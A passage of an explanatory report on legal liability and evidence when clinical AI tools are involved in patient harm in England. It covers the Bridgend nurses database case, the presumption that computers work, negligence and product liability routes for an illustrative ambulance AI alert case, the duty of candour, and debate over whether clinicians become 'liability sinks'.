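The prosecution had supplied the contents of the reject folder early in the case, but no one recognised their importance, and the court learned of them only during the hearing. The judge adjourned so that Thimbleby and Phillip Starling, an expert from the research organisation ECRI, could study them together. They found 18,546 rejected tests. None matched the missing readings, but the file names and the uneven spread of dates suggested that large amounts of data had disappeared from the folder, so the lack of a match did not prove the prosecution's case.

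The Abbott specialist, Nick Reece, could not say what had happened to the rejected results. He had gone to the hospital in 2013 to help with a faulty system and did not know about any investigation. He remembered searching for particular staff IDs, but not whose they were or what he found. The results might have gone back into the main database, in which case the prosecution's argument could still have worked, or somebody might have deleted them.

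Judge Crowther therefore excluded the database evidence in October 2015. He ruled that it would invite the jury to conclude that the missing readings had never entered the system, which the data could not show. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the court discharged both nurses. He criticised the parties for leaving the question until the trial, after hundreds of hours of work and a long wait for the nurses and the patients' families.

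Three other nurses from the ward had already pleaded guilty to wilful neglect. BBC's *Nurses jailed over faked results* reports that two went to prison and one received a community order. RCNi's *Three nurses struck off for faking patient blood sugar readings* reports that the nursing regulator later struck all three off, and that one patient had gone more than a day without a genuine test. Thimbleby, who was a defence expert, writes that there was no poor care at all. The guilty pleas count against such a sweeping statement, but they also meant that no jury heard the database evidence tested in those three cases.

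After the trial collapsed, the hospital resumed disciplinary proceedings against a nurse and relied on the same database. It argued that an employer needs less proof than a criminal court. That is true, but nobody knew what a missing record meant, and a lower standard of proof doesn't fix that problem.

An ambulance trust could make the same mistake. Suppose the call handler in the snoring husband's case says that no alert appeared, but the supplier's log shows one at 1 minute 10 seconds. The log may correctly record an alert that never reached the screen, or an engineer may have edited the file. Before deciding that the call handler is lying, a manager who has only an export of the log should find out who made the export, what it leaves out and whether anyone changed the original.

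Garden Court Chambers' *Tom Wainwright secures acquittal for nurse accused of stealing drugs* describes a case similar to Bridgend, the trial of a London children's nurse accused of taking medicines from computerised cabinets. The trial ended after prosecution witnesses accepted that they couldn't explain errors in the cabinets' reports. Garden Court is the defence barrister's chambers, so the account gives one side's view.

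### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is some evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed that requirement because it had become burdensome for routine records, and the common-law presumption applied again.

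The person who needs to challenge the record usually can't inspect the system that produced it. In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on shortfalls recorded by the Horizon accounting software, which had faults the defendants could not demonstrate. Crowther's ruling doesn't mention the presumption and relies instead on a court's power to exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair. But the police and the hospital had in effect made the same presumption, and it took two experts and a late disclosure to overturn it.

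In early 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption. Anyone preparing a case should check whether the rule has changed since.

If the presumption is applied to an AI alert, a court might presume that the software recorded the time of the alert correctly. It shouldn't presume that the model was right about the patient, because a model that misses 16% of arrests may be working exactly as its maker intended. Lawyers could easily confuse reliable recording with accurate prediction, so a witness from the trust should be ready to explain the difference.

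### Recent reports about clinical AI

Regulators are now receiving more claims that AI products have injured patients. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* looks at TruDi, a system that helps surgeons navigate inside the sinuses. Its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. In those three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, and it has received more since.

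A rise after the change is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the device more often, or reported problems more readily once they knew it contained AI. The FDA's reports can't show whether the AI was the cause, for the reasons already given. *From model failure to system harm* reports that 44.9% of the radiology AI products in one analysis had received software updates, so an investigator who doesn't know which version was in use may be comparing two different tools.

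The case over TruDi, a surgical device, is not directly relevant to ambulance alerts. The wrongful-death claim in Seattle, which a public monitor linked to AI, is not relevant either, because the call took place before the live prompts began. An ambulance trust in England facing the first claim over an AI alert would therefore have to rely on general legal principles.

### Why a safety finding does not decide who is liable

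In the invented case described earlier, the trust found that chest compressions began about two minutes late, that the script had recorded snoring as breathing, and that a local rule let the call handler close a correct alert. The widow's lawyers could use those facts, but they would still have to prove several things that the trust's investigators had no power to decide.

| Legal route | Who answers for the harm | What has to be shown | What the safety finding leaves open |
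|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the call handler | Normally the trust, as employer | Care below a reasonable standard, which caused the harm | Whether the patient would probably have lived |
| Negligence by the trust itself | The trust | Unreasonable decisions about rules, training or the tool | Whether a reasonable trust would have decided differently |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm | Whether the software is legally a product, and whether a missed case is a defect |
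| Contract | The supplier, to the trust | A broken promise in the contract | What the supplier promised, and any limit on what it must pay |

**Negligence.** An ambulance service owes a patient a duty of care once it has accepted a 999 call about them, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000). It is harder to determine what reasonable care requires. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the test for doctors. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

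A court would probably compare a call handler with a reasonably competent call handler, not with a doctor. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), the Supreme Court took a similar approach to a hospital receptionist who gave a patient misleading information about the waiting time. Under that standard, the substitution test would be valuable evidence. If 14 of 20 colleagues closed the same alert and the local rule allowed it, the call handler has a strong defence. The trust may not, because a court could find that closing alerts without asking about the patient's breathing was illogical however many people did it, and that managers should have noticed.

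Berz explains that a clinician who follows official guidance usually has good evidence of reasonable care, while one who departs from it may need to explain why. If the local rule had required the call handler to ask about breathing again, the call handler would need to explain closing the alert after four seconds.

Berz argues that an AI tool's better average performance doesn't by itself create a duty to follow it. In her view, a duty to use or rely on the tool arises only when an institution has endorsed it and the clinician has enough information to judge its advice. In this example, the software detects more cardiac arrests than people do and the trust endorsed it, but the alert gave no reasons and was wrong about four times in five. A duty for the call handler to obey such an alert seems hard to justify, though a duty to ask one more question seems much more plausible.

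**Missing records.** The family has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), which could be impossible if the supplier has deleted its logs. But Berz argues from existing case law that a court may draw an adverse inference when a party fails to keep or disclose information it controlled. If a log is missing, the trust's investigators might therefore write "we could not establish whether the software was running", while a judge might infer that the log would have counted against whoever lost it. These conclusions are compatible because the investigators are reporting what they know, but the judge also has to decide who bears the consequences of the missing evidence.

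Many claims about cardiac arrest will fail on causation. Suppose a cardiologist estimates that the husband had a 30% chance of survival with prompt compressions, and that the delay cut it to 20%. He would probably have died even with prompt compressions, so the claim for his death would normally fail, although the delay removed a third of his chance. English courts do not generally award damages for a lost chance of survival in clinical negligence cases. If his chance with prompt compressions had been 60%, the claim might succeed. The two-minute delay, its causes and the lessons for the trust would be the same in both cases.

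**Product liability.** Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. It is uncertain whether AI alert software supplied without equipment counts as a product under the Act. It is also unclear how a court would treat an error that the manufacturer had warned about. If the supplier stated that the tool misses 16 in every 100 cardiac arrests, one miss would not obviously make it defective. A faulty update that doubled the misses would be a much better basis for a claim, and so would marketing that encouraged call handlers to assume that no alert meant no arrest.

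The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and to prove a defect in technically complex cases. It doesn't govern claims in England, but suppliers that sell in both England and the EU will have to prepare for it.

The widow has no contract with the supplier, so the terms matter mainly to the trust. If the trust pays compensation, it may seek a contribution from the supplier. The contract might cap that amount, or make the trust responsible for the alert threshold and for training. A cap that seemed routine at the time of purchase could therefore determine who pays for a software fault, and the trust's safety report would not cover this.

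### What the family must be told

In England, a statutory duty of candour requires the trust to tell the patient or family about an incident that appears to have caused death or significant harm, even if legal responsibility is still unsettled. The trust must do so as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what it knows, explain what it will look into and apologise. An apology is not in itself an admission of liability.

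The duty applies to facts the trust already has, even if they are uncomfortable or incomplete. In the husband's case, a manager could tell the widow in the first conversation that the software gave an alert for cardiac arrest, that the call handler closed it, and that the trust doesn't yet know why. The full report could take months. If the manager waited for it and she first learned about the software at the inquest, she might reasonably wonder what else the trust had left out.

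Such openness may invite a claim, as managers sometimes fear, but the trust is not entitled to avoid a claim that follows from a true account.

### What people told the National Commission about liability

The National Commission on AI in healthcare asked the public and the health sector about liability in a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, and has since published its recommendations. MHRA (2026) summarised the 761 responses, of which around two-thirds came from individuals and a third from organisations. Yorkshire is the only NHS ambulance trust on the published list of organisations.

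Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group thought existing law was either unfit for AI or had gaps, but the groups disagreed about how serious the problem was. Among patients and the public, 75% thought the law was unfit. About half of healthcare professionals and healthcare providers agreed, and about a third thought it only had gaps. In industry, 62% thought existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty, and 14% were satisfied with current law.

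These are the views of people who chose to respond, so they don't measure public opinion. They also don't show that the law is inadequate, since few respondents can have seen a court apply it to clinical AI. The pattern is still understandable, because a company can insure against moderate uncertainty, while a patient who has to find out which of three organisations to sue may give up.

Respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about whether liability should fall on the professional who makes the final decision, the provider that deploys the tool or the manufacturer. Many wanted it shared according to what each party controls. This is sensible, but it requires evidence of who controlled what. For an AI alert, the manufacturer may control the model, the trust may control the threshold and the training, and a national body may control the script, while the call handler controls only how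 they use the few seconds they have to consider the alert.

The question also prompted respondents to think of a professional who wrongly overrides a correct answer or follows an incorrect one. Neither situation quite describes a missed case, in which the software gives no answer and the call handler may not notice that there is anything to accept or reject. The responses are therefore weak evidence about the kind of failure that could matter most in a control room.

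In September 2026, the law firm Browne Jacobson expected the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce to publish its statement on liability for AI harms shortly. The taskforce is a group of legal experts chaired by the Master of the Rolls, and its statements can influence judges but do not bind them. It had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the family can't sue the software, and any liability has to fall on a person or an organisation.

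### Do clinicians absorb the blame?

Some lawyers and safety researchers worry that clinicians will be held liable by default, and call a clinician in that position a "liability sink". The supplier describes its product as advice and leaves the decision to the clinician, who can then be blamed for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. The clinician has the least influence over how the tool works but is the easiest person to connect to the harm, because they made the last decision before it happened.

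The argument applies closely to AI alerts, because the log records every alert that a call handler dismisses. The MHRA reports that one public body told the Commission that responsibility should be explicit "rather than implicitly pushed onto frontline clinicians".

There are good objections to the "sink" label. An NHS trust normally pays for its employees' negligence, so the call handler is unlikely to lose any money, and the trust arguably fits the label better. Using the label also risks treating every finding against a clinician as unfair. A call handler who hears gasping, sees an alert and ignores both has made a mistake that no contract or product design forced on them. Some respondents to the call for evidence thought the professional should be liable because they have the final say about the patient's care, and healthcare professionals wanted to keep clinical accountability.

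Berz takes a position between the two. She would keep the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker but move part of the burden of justification to those who design, approve and endorse the tool. That works reasonably well for a doctor with time to question a recommendation, but less well for a call handler who has four seconds, can't examine the model and may receive no alert.

The objection is right about money, but the nurses at Bridgend faced prosecution, suspension and disciplinary hearings, none of which an employer's insurance could undo. For a call handler, the comparable risks are dismissal, a hostile inquest and a reputation among colleagues as the person who ignored the computer. A trust can reduce these risks before any law changes by writing down what staff must do when an alert appears, accepting responsibility for cases where no alert appears, and refusing to discipline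 anyone based on a log that nobody independent has checked.
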